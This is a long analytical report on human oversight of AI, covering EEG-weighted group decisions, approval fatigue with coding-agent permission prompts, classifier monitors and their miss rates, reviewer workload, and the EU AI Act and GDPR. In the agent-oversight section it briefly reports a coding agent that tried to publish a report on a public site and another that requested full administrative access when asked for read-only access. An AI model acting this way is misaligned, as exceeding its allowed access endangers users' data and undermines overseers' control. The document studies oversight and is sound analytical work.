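In laboratory experiments, groups of people make somewhat fewer mistakes when a computer uses their brain signals to weight each vote. Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. Often, adding another person or asking people how confident they are helps as much or more. Evidence about groups that include an AI is much more limited and comes from small experiments in which researchers assembled the groups on a computer afterwards.

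### How a collaborative BCI weights votes

A collaborative BCI combines brain signals from several people to reach one group decision. Early versions tried to read each person's answer from their EEG, but these groups always did worse than groups of the same size pressing buttons. Riccardo Poli, Davide Valeriani and Caterina Cinel at the University of Essex therefore had people answer by pressing buttons and used EEG only to estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

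Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017), in *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, trained a separate decoder for each person:

1. The person judged 320 pictures for which the researchers knew the right answer.
2. The computer kept 1.5 seconds of EEG from the moment each picture appeared, and another 1.5 seconds around the button press.
3. It found the mixtures of electrodes whose signals differed most between right and wrong answers, and reduced each recording to two numbers. The response time was a third number, because people tend to answer more slowly when they are unsure.
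4. A formula fitted to 288 of the pictures turned the three numbers into a probability that the answer was right. The researchers tested it on the other 32, and repeated this until every picture had served as a test.

If an answer is right with probability p and people's errors are independent, the best weight for the vote is

ln(p/(1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right. Each independent vote multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition.

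Suppose one person answers "target" and the decoder estimates a 0.9 chance that this is right. Two others answer "none", each with an estimated 0.6 chance of being right. A simple majority vote gives "none", but a weighted vote gives "target". The weight for "target" is 2.20, while the two weights for "none" are 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. The difference of 1.39 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a 0.8 probability that "target" is right.

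That figure assumes that half the pictures contain a target. If only a quarter do, the probability falls to 0.57. The figure also depends on an accurate decoder. If the confident person's true chance of being right is 0.7, the two answers are about equally likely, so overruling the majority doesn't help the group.

Valeriani and his co-authors used a more cautious rule in which the weight is p itself. "None" would then win the example by 1.2 to 0.9. Under this rule, a confident minority seldom outvotes a majority, so the weights mainly break ties.

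### Tests on groups of people

In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014), 10 people saw two sets of shapes, each for a tenth of a second or less, and decided whether the sets matched. They worked alone, and the researchers then formed every possible group from their recorded answers. Individuals were wrong 12.5% of the time on average. The table shows how often groups were wrong.

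| People in the group | Majority vote | Weighted by response time | Weighted by EEG | Weighted by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.5% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

Two people with equal votes do no better than one, because a coin toss has to settle every disagreement. Weighting a pair's votes by EEG and response time removes about 28 errors in 1,000 decisions. Weighting by response time alone removes 22 of those errors and doesn't require an EEG cap. Adding a third person with an unweighted vote removes 53. Poli and colleagues acknowledge that a small group would probably choose response time alone.

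The 2017 experiments used a more realistic task, in which people looked for a polar bear among penguins in a picture shown for a quarter of a second. In one experiment, 10 people also rated their confidence after each answer. Weighting answers by EEG and response time beat a plain majority at every group size from two to nine. It was better than weighting by stated confidence in groups of two, four, six and eight, no different in groups of three and nine, and worse in groups of five and seven. EEG's contribution beyond response time was significant at seven of eight group sizes in one experiment, but at only three of eight in the other.

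These significance tests make the results look more certain than they are. Ten people can form 252 different groups of five, and each person belongs to half of them. A test that counts the groups as separate observations shows that the method worked for those 10 people, but is much weaker evidence that it would work for another 10.

One result does favour brain signals over asking people how confident they are. Valeriani and colleagues had seven pairs do the polar-bear task in separate rooms. After each picture, the partners saw each other's answer and confidence and could change their minds. Their stated confidence then no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones, but confidence estimated from EEG and response time still did. Seeing an AI's opinion might distort stated confidence in the same way.

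However, the pairs' first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the people who had worked alone and rated their confidence. The two groups were made up of different volunteers, so part of the gap may not be due to communication. The decoder's advantage was not significant for the real pairs. It became significant only when the researchers combined pairs into larger groups whose members had never all interacted.

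### An AI as a voting member

In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) added a neural network to a group of people. Ten people saw 288 images of crowds for 0.3 seconds each and decided whether a particular face was present. The face appeared in a quarter of the images. The network classified the same images.

| | All images | Images with the face | Images without it |
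| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 72.3% right | 56.9% | 77.4% |
| Network | 84.4% right | 41.7% | 98.6% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 75%, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well people and the network found faces. The network missed more than half of the faces but rarely raised a false alarm. People found more of the faces, so each had something to contribute.

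Valeriani and Poli report that their combined groups were up to 35% more accurate than the network, the average participant and unassisted groups of the same size. The 35% gain cannot be over the network, which was 84.4% accurate, because the groups' accuracy would then exceed 100%. If the gain is over the average participant, the groups were about 98% accurate, and the gain includes the benefits of a larger group and of the network as well as any benefit from EEG.

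For groups of two to six people, adding the network's vote helped more than weighting the human votes by EEG. In groups of at least three people plus the network, weighted votes beat equal votes. But the weighted version also used the network's own confidence, so the difference cannot be attributed to EEG alone.

The combination closest to human oversight is one person with the network. If a coin toss settles their disagreements, their expected accuracy is the average of the two, about 78%, six points below the network alone. Valeriani and Poli found no significant difference in accuracy between the coin toss and a vote weighted by EEG and the network's confidence. With only 10 such pairs, they could have missed a modest gain, but the experiment offers no evidence that brain signals made a person and an AI together more accurate than the AI alone.

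They suggest testing groups of networks to see whether people are still needed for the best results. Vision models have improved greatly since 2019, and none of the experiments described here includes a current one. With a more accurate model, the decoder would have to be better at detecting when the person, rather than the model, was right.

Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a similar vote for building sites, where a worker and a computer-vision system would jointly decide whether a scene is dangerous. In *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition*, Zhou and Liao (2022) recorded EEG from 70 construction workers who judged 120 photographs, half of which showed hazards such as missing edge protection. The workers called 76% of the hazardous scenes dangerous, but also 51% of the safe ones.

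The recordings and answers were real, but the next steps were simulated. Zhou and Liao fitted bell curves to the EEG readings for hazardous and safe scenes, then drew 10,000 artificial readings from them to estimate how well a threshold could separate the two. They also used simulation to choose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence, defined by the same log odds as in the voting example. With the best EEG measure, a hazardous scene would produce a higher reading than a safe one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

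The study provides evidence that EEG contains some information about what workers perceive. However, none of its results combine a worker's vote with a machine's, so they don't show whether the proposed joint vote improves decisions.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Rating one's confidence can take a few seconds, and some decisions must be made sooner. In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues present a system that offers a group decision as soon as the fastest member answers, then updates it every 100 milliseconds. It uses one decoder for people who have only answered and another for those who have also rated their confidence. In most cases, accuracy levelled off before everyone had responded.

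The researchers tested it on two simulated military tasks, each with 10 people. In the first, a figure appeared for a quarter of a second in a dark corridor. In the second, a figure walked towards an outpost at night. Participants had to say whether the figure wore a helmet or a cap. On average, they were right 80% of the time in the first task and 86% in the second.

These tests provide the best evidence that EEG adds something to response time and stated confidence. Weights based on all three beat weights based on only the latter two at every group size from two to eight in the corridor, and at five of those seven sizes at the outpost. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the weaker outpost result to the figure's gradual approach, which triggers a less sharp response in the brain.

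The system also had to work out when the figure appeared, so it looked for a sudden change between video frames. This removes the need for a timing switch like the one under Baxter's arm, but only for video.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that, for ethical reasons, an AI should not make potentially lethal decisions alone. This argument for keeping a person in the loop applies whether or not the person makes the decision more accurate. They accept that computer vision might seem a better solution for such tasks, but they did not test a vision system on either task.

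*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*, a newer preprint by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), is less favourable to EEG. In its experiment, 23 people had to identify targets on the ground from a simulated drone, without advice from an AI. They were right 94% of the time in daylight and 78% in dim light, the high-workload condition.

The researchers trained the decoder on other people's recordings, so a new user would not need to provide examples. However, the decoder was weak. In dim light, it classed as wrong 46% of wrong decisions and about 35% of right ones.

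A simple majority of 16 people was already right on 94% to 99% of all trials, so the researchers looked only at votes that were tied or nearly tied. The table shows how often different weights gave the correct decision on those votes.

| | Weighted by EEG | Weighted by stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dim light, 16 people | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Daylight, 8 people | About 10% | 94.3% |

In daylight, people made so few errors that the decoder had little to learn from. An uninformative signal would have settled about half of the votes correctly, so a score of 10% means the weights consistently favoured the wrong side. A decoder that helps tired or overloaded people could therefore make their decisions much worse when conditions improve.

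Even the 88% may be due less to EEG than it seems. Targets were harder to recognise than other objects, and votes were more evenly split when a target was present, so a rule that labelled every tied object a target might have done well without brain signals. The experiment did not test such a rule.

Baker and colleagues argue that EEG has an advantage over stated confidence because it is available before the person answers. The advantage is narrower in practice, because their analysis used EEG recorded up to 100 milliseconds before each button press, and a live system would not know when the person was about to press.

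### When the AI's advice is wrong

A group vote gives little protection against an AI that misleads everyone at once. Brain signals might help if the brain registers what is there before the AI's advice changes the person's answer. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) is an early preprint on this problem in drone teams. Baker, Hinton and colleagues analysed data from 17 people who searched for targets with an AI's help in a later preprint, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026).

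A marker around each object turned red if the AI judged the object a target and blue otherwise. One AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time. The other took about a second or longer and was right 90% of the time. The last row below is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 78% | 90% |
| Person, when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
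| Person, when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Person overall | 79.0% | 87.4% |

People working with the fast AI were barely more accurate than the AI alone, and those working with the slow AI were less accurate than the AI alone. People also responded differently to wrong advice from the two AIs. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the AI's speed and say people followed the fast AI blindly. But the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of accuracy.

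Unlike the decoders in the Essex experiments, this one estimated from EEG whether the person had seen a target. Its estimate counted for half of the person's vote. When the fast AI was wrong, the decoder was right 70.1% of the time, much more often than the people were.

The researchers then simulated teams. When the fast AI was wrong, adding EEG raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.2% to 81.8%. When the slow AI was wrong, adding EEG raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.9% to 92.8%, while doubling the team to eight people without EEG raised it to 100%, about twice the gain.

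In practice, users don't know in advance when the AI is wrong, so the benefit of EEG should be judged across all decisions. The fast AI was wrong 22% of the time, so a gain of 7.6 points on those decisions is worth about 1.7 points overall. This estimate assumes that EEG does no harm when the AI is right, but Baker and colleagues report the EEG-assisted results only for wrong advice.

Other weaknesses make the result preliminary. The baseline was a vote weighted by response time, even though participants had also rated their confidence. The preprint argues that wrong advice makes people's confidence less reliable, which is plausible given the polar-bear pairs, but a direct comparison with a confidence-weighted vote would have tested this. The researchers also searched for the part of the session and the response-time limit at which the decoder worked best, which can inflate its measured accuracy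 unless the search is kept separate from the test. The preprint also describes the light inconsistently, as always dim in one passage and as alternating in another.

Baker and colleagues cite 11.7 million simulated team decisions as a source of statistical confidence. But the simulations recombine only about 5,000 real decisions, made by 17 people who each judged about 300 objects, so they don't increase the number of people sampled.

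### What a decoder would need at work

The decoders in the Essex experiments had to learn from each user's mistakes. Participants in the face search made about 80 errors each in 288 images, which gave the decoder plenty of examples. A radiologist who is wrong on 5% of scans would have to read 1,600 scans with known answers to provide as many errors. Fitting the cap and practising the task also took about 45 minutes in the face search. The drone decoder trained on other people's data avoids much of this work, but it rated a third of people's correct decisions as doubtful.

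A hospital with 1,600 labelled scans could use them to learn how well each radiologist's stated confidence predicts her accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues used confidence ratings in this way to combine people's answers with a neural network's. The hospital should try this before brain signals, because it needs no equipment and the main burden is the time it takes to give a rating.

The tasks also suited EEG unusually well. Most involved two possible answers and a picture that disappeared within a third of a second, so people often had to guess, whereas a radiologist can look at a scan again, compare it with an older one or ask a colleague. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect poorer results in more complex environments. They also think that strenuous exercise or intense mental fatigue would probably make their approach unusable, yet fatigue is one of the conditions in which an overseer most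 needs help.

Apart from the polar-bear pairs, researchers formed the groups only in the analysis, so members could not discuss a case or react to being outvoted. None of these experiments tested professionals who received wrong AI advice in their real work. It is therefore unknown whether a misled radiologist's EEG would reveal her error, or would do so only after she had noticed it.

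## Can people keep up with AI agents, and would brain interfaces help?

An AI agent is harder to oversee than a tool that gives one answer, because it works towards a goal in many steps, and each step can change something before anyone checks the result. While the head-scan tool can only be wrong about a scan, a coding agent reads files, runs commands, and edits and publishes programs, so it can delete the wrong file or send data to the wrong place.

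Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two actions by the company's coding agent that an automatic check blocked. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A person who reviewed only the finished work might have missed both.

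Small error rates also add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. Agents can repair some mistakes, but not a leak or the loss of the only copy of a file. Their tasks are getting longer. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

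### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make human oversight harder, starting with the workload. The person who uses an agent usually oversees it too, so she has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plan, its individual steps and their side effects. The agent produces text and commands faster than she can read them, and it keeps interrupting her to ask for permission.

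People who oversee AI agents take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Overseers also lose skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

Developers often train models using people's approvals as a sign that the model did well. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

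The paper is a position paper with no new experiments, and the evidence for the steps in its argument varies in strength. Automation bias is well established in other settings, while the evidence on skill loss conflicts. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on developers' reports of their own experience and on studies of people who trusted chatbots too much. They also cite EEG evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker brain connectivity, but that doesn't show that those people would catch fewer errors. Confirming the central claim would require following overseers of agents for months and measuring whether the share of errors they catch falls. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

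One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while a person using an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt.

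### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and says that such prompting leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

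People who approve nearly every request may still be reviewing carefully, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence of how carefully people review. Partway through each tester's session on a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

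The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The drop supports Mitchell and colleagues' account of what happens within a single session, but it is not evidence of a lasting loss of ability.

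Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic reports that in real sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with auto mode (2.4%). But those percentages come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, and users chose the mode themselves. A careful reviewer may well do better than the testers. Anthropic conceded that an earlier version of the classifier was "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. That version missed 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped a user's instructions.

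Many users had already stopped approving every action. According to Anthropic, users bypassed permission prompts from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions, and by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Experience seems to make users more likely to skip approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an Anthropic study of February 2026, that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News.

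The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they monitored the agent and intervened when needed. More interruptions could mean they watched attentively, but an agent that doesn't wait for approval also gives people more occasions to interrupt it. In the same study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent may have improved and needed less intervention, or the staff may have been paying less attention.

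### How many reviewers would it take?

If each agent takes r consequential actions per second and a person needs t seconds to review one, then N agents need

N × r × t

people reviewing without pause.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, put the number of agents working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform at about 30,000 in August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. As a rough estimate, if each agent took one consequential action every ten minutes and each review took 30 seconds, the platform would need 30,000 × (1/600) × 30 = 1,500 people reviewing without pause. Covering those 1,500 places day and night would take 6,300 employees working 40-hour weeks, before breaks and holidays.

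The ten-minute figure is an assumption, but Anthropic also reported that its monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. The table compares four policies, each with 30-second reviews. The third row assumes one consequential action in 100 is irreversible.

| What people review | Cases per day | People reviewing without pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
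| Every decision | 32 million | 11,200 |
| One action per agent every ten minutes | 4.3 million | 1,500 |
| Only the irreversible actions among these | 43,000 | 15 |
| Only the decisions that the monitor blocked | 690 | About a quarter of one person |

Reviewing only irreversible actions saves enough labour to make careful review practical. With 150 people reviewing at any one time, each irreversible action could get five minutes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works roughly this way. He runs three or four sessions at once without prompts, but reviews the agent's work item by item when it affects other teams. The main difficulty is deciding which actions count as irreversible. Sending an email looks routine but cannot be undone, and several reversible steps can together do permanent damage.

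Random sampling measures common mistakes well but often misses rare ones. If reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, or a million errors in a billion decisions. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, they would have to check 3 million decisions without finding an error, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

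Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. An agent without the password to a customer database can't log in and delete it, even if its overseer isn't watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, and don't have to increase it whenever the agent becomes more capable. But someone must foresee a danger to set a limit against it, and users tend to loosen limits that slow them down. Many of the rules that Claude Code users wrote were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

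Anthropic relies mainly on AI filters to oversee its agents. One monitor checks every action before it happens. A second reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two records per 1,000 are flagged, so people see roughly one in every one to two million.

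That is manageable, but the main risk becomes the dangerous decisions the monitor misses. Suppose half of the decisions blocked in August were dangerous, and the monitor caught 89% of dangerous decisions, as auto mode did in the experiment. About 1,300 dangerous decisions would have gone ahead that month. People could find these only by checking decisions the monitor had allowed.

### When one AI helps a person check another

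Besides selecting cases, an AI can summarise an agent's work, point out weaknesses, or argue for and against a decision. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people check systems more capable than themselves. The main weakness of the AI's help is that the person may accept its framing of the question and then look for evidence that supports that framing.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong but not their accuracy overall.

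In the second study, people searched the internet to check the model's longer answers, and one group also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. This is discouraging because independent research is supposed to be the safeguard against a misleading assistant. However, the participants were not experts in the subjects.

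Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the original gain may have come from people simply using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise following the model. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it doesn't require them to recognise a bad argument.

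An overseer of agents faces the same difficulty. If an assistant describes 40 deletions as "routine cleanup", it has largely decided the case before she sees it. She is better protected if she can see the commands themselves and the assistant must also give the best argument for refusing them. Using a different model as the assistant may also help, because a copy of the agent is likely to share its blind spots. Even with these safeguards, someone must be able to understand the commands.

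### Goals and stopping points

People may be more useful if they decide what an agent should do and where it must stop, and leave most of the steps to automatic checks. Anthropic's data offer some support for this. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests for individual permissions but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Users often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have detected a danger, but the rejections suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them.

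People also seem to have more to contribute at this level. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it chooses goals, and the company's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that agents did better work for people who understood more about the task. An agent may be better than its user at writing software, but the user and the people the software affects should still decide what it is for, regardless of whose judgement is more accurate.

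The workload is also easier to manage, though not trivial. If each of 30,000 agents needed a new plan every eight hours and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, 625 people would have to work without pause. Each decision would get 20 times as long as in the original calculation.

An approved plan is not enough, because an agent can depart from it. The agent that nearly put a report on a public site first tried to upload it to an internal drive, and changed course only when the upload failed. A stopping point would catch such a change if the software prevented the agent from publishing anything until a person agreed. A person also needs a way to halt all the agents at once, since stopping them one by one would take too long.

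### Would a faster connection to the brain help?

Neuralink's co-founder, Elon Musk, has argued for years that people cannot keep pace with AI because they communicate with computers too slowly. In his view, typing and speaking have low bandwidth, meaning they carry little information per second, and a brain implant could increase it enough to keep AI connected to what people want.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, offered evidence against the idea that brain interfaces would help people keep up with AI agents. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a yes/no choice carries one. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that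 each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers alone can't explain why people's output is so slow. In blindfolded contests, players study a Rubik's Cube before they solve it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. An expert memorizes an arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, which is roughly 12 bits per second, before making any moves. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the bottleneck seems to lie in the brain's processing, between the senses and the muscles. They predict that an implant would leave Musk communicating at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

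Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, because the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person balanced and coordinate the muscles. This is a strong objection to 10 bits per second as a measure of everything the brain does, but it matters less for oversight, which requires deliberate judgements about unfamiliar plans.

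The count also depends on what the researcher treats as a possible choice. It gives a typed sentence the same score whether the typist is copying it or has just had an important idea. And because it comes from people using ordinary bodies and brains, it cannot rule out that some future device would change how the brain processes information. The implants now in trials are more modest and mostly read intended movements. In 2024, Neuralink reported that its first participant had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. This was a large gain for a man paralysed below the shoulders, but it only brought him close to ordinary speed.

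Oversight needs very little output from the reviewer, since an approval or refusal carries at most one bit. If pressing the key takes half a second of a 30-second review, an implant that eliminated that half-second would cut the number of reviewers needed from 1,500 to 1,475. The reviewer spends the other 29.5 seconds reading the request, working out what it would change and deciding whether that is acceptable. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a similar limit at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than that part's share of the total time.

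Musk's proposal makes more sense for setting goals, where a person may have a lot to express. But at Zheng and Meister's rate, someone could type a 1,000-word specification, which contains roughly 5,000 bits, in about eight minutes. Most of the work in writing a good specification is deciding what it should say. An implant that sent information into the brain would not obviously help either, since an overseer's eyes already deliver far more than she can think about. To let people keep pace with agents, an implant would have to improve their understanding or judgement, and no existing implant does that.

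## What do laws require of the human in the loop?

Few laws require a person to approve every decision an AI system makes. The European Union's AI Act mainly requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a person can monitor them and step in. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. European data protection law is stricter about some decisions, such as refusing a loan, which a machine generally may not make alone.

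### What the AI Act asks of companies and hospitals

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the head-scan tool, these are the software company and the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule as it stood in July 2026. The company must design the tool so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. It must also supply the tool in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

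- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

A person on the loop can do all of this, and the word "reverse" implies that an output may take effect before anyone has looked at it.

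The company has to make oversight possible, which is easier than making it effective. A training slide about automation bias might keep the radiologist "aware" of it without changing any decisions. The people in Recchia and colleagues' experiments knew that the model could be wrong, but its output still misled them.

A stricter reading could rest on the word "effectively". If tests showed that radiologists missed most of the tool's errors, the company would struggle to argue that people can effectively oversee the tool. No court has had to decide this, because the duties don't apply yet.

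The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool and suspend its use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. A radiologist with 15 seconds per scan arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. Neither article places a duty on the radiologist herself.

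### The two-person check

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where it does put people in the loop. If a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a watch list, for example, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

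Suppose each checker rejects half of the false matches and 5% of the true ones. If their errors are independent, a quarter of the false matches pass both checks, compared with half for a single checker, and the share of true matches wrongly rejected rises from 5% to almost 10%. If the same resemblance fools both checkers, the second check adds very little. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first decided.

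The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These areas include the uses in which a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were originally to apply from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

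| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

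The head-scan tool would probably fall under the August 2028 date because it is a medical device. But systems already on the market by the relevant date, except those intended for public authorities, need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore install a tool in July 2028 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The separate duty to choose trained overseers for high-risk systems remains.

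### When a human step is too thin to count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

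Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" in Article 22 had long worried lawyers. A bank might hire a clerk to click "approve" on every automated refusal and claim that a human had decided. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, are meant to prevent this by requiring more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

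The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that only lenders made decisions.

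The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023), a journal of constitutional law, identifies as central to the CJEU's reasoning. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap, because applicants might have no right to learn the logic of the score that determined the bank's refusal if only the refusal counted as a decision.

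Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national law validly permitted such scoring.

The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone sign it, but it does not specify how often a lender must depart from a score for the decision to count as the lender's own. The rate of agreement would be a poor test, since even a careful clerk rarely overrides a score that is nearly always right. A lender that told its clerks to disagree occasionally, to look independent, would make its decisions worse. If a score leads to the right yes/no decision 98% of the time and a clerk reverses a random 5% of the decisions, accuracy falls to 93.2%.

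In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a second omnibus, on data and cybersecurity. The law firm Freshfields expects agreement on that package in the first half of 2027.

### China's policy since 2017

China's 2017 plan treated the human in the loop mainly as a way to make machines more capable, while the country's later industrial policy promotes human-machine collaboration mainly as a source of growth. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) call for an economy and society "characterized by human-computer coordination". This includes new forms of organisation in which people and AI work together, AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and "human-computer symbiosis" in social governance. The target is for more than 90% of the relevant users to have adopted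 AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

The document calls for transparent, trustworthy AI and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. It lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as dangers. But its section on safety gives no role to a human overseer.

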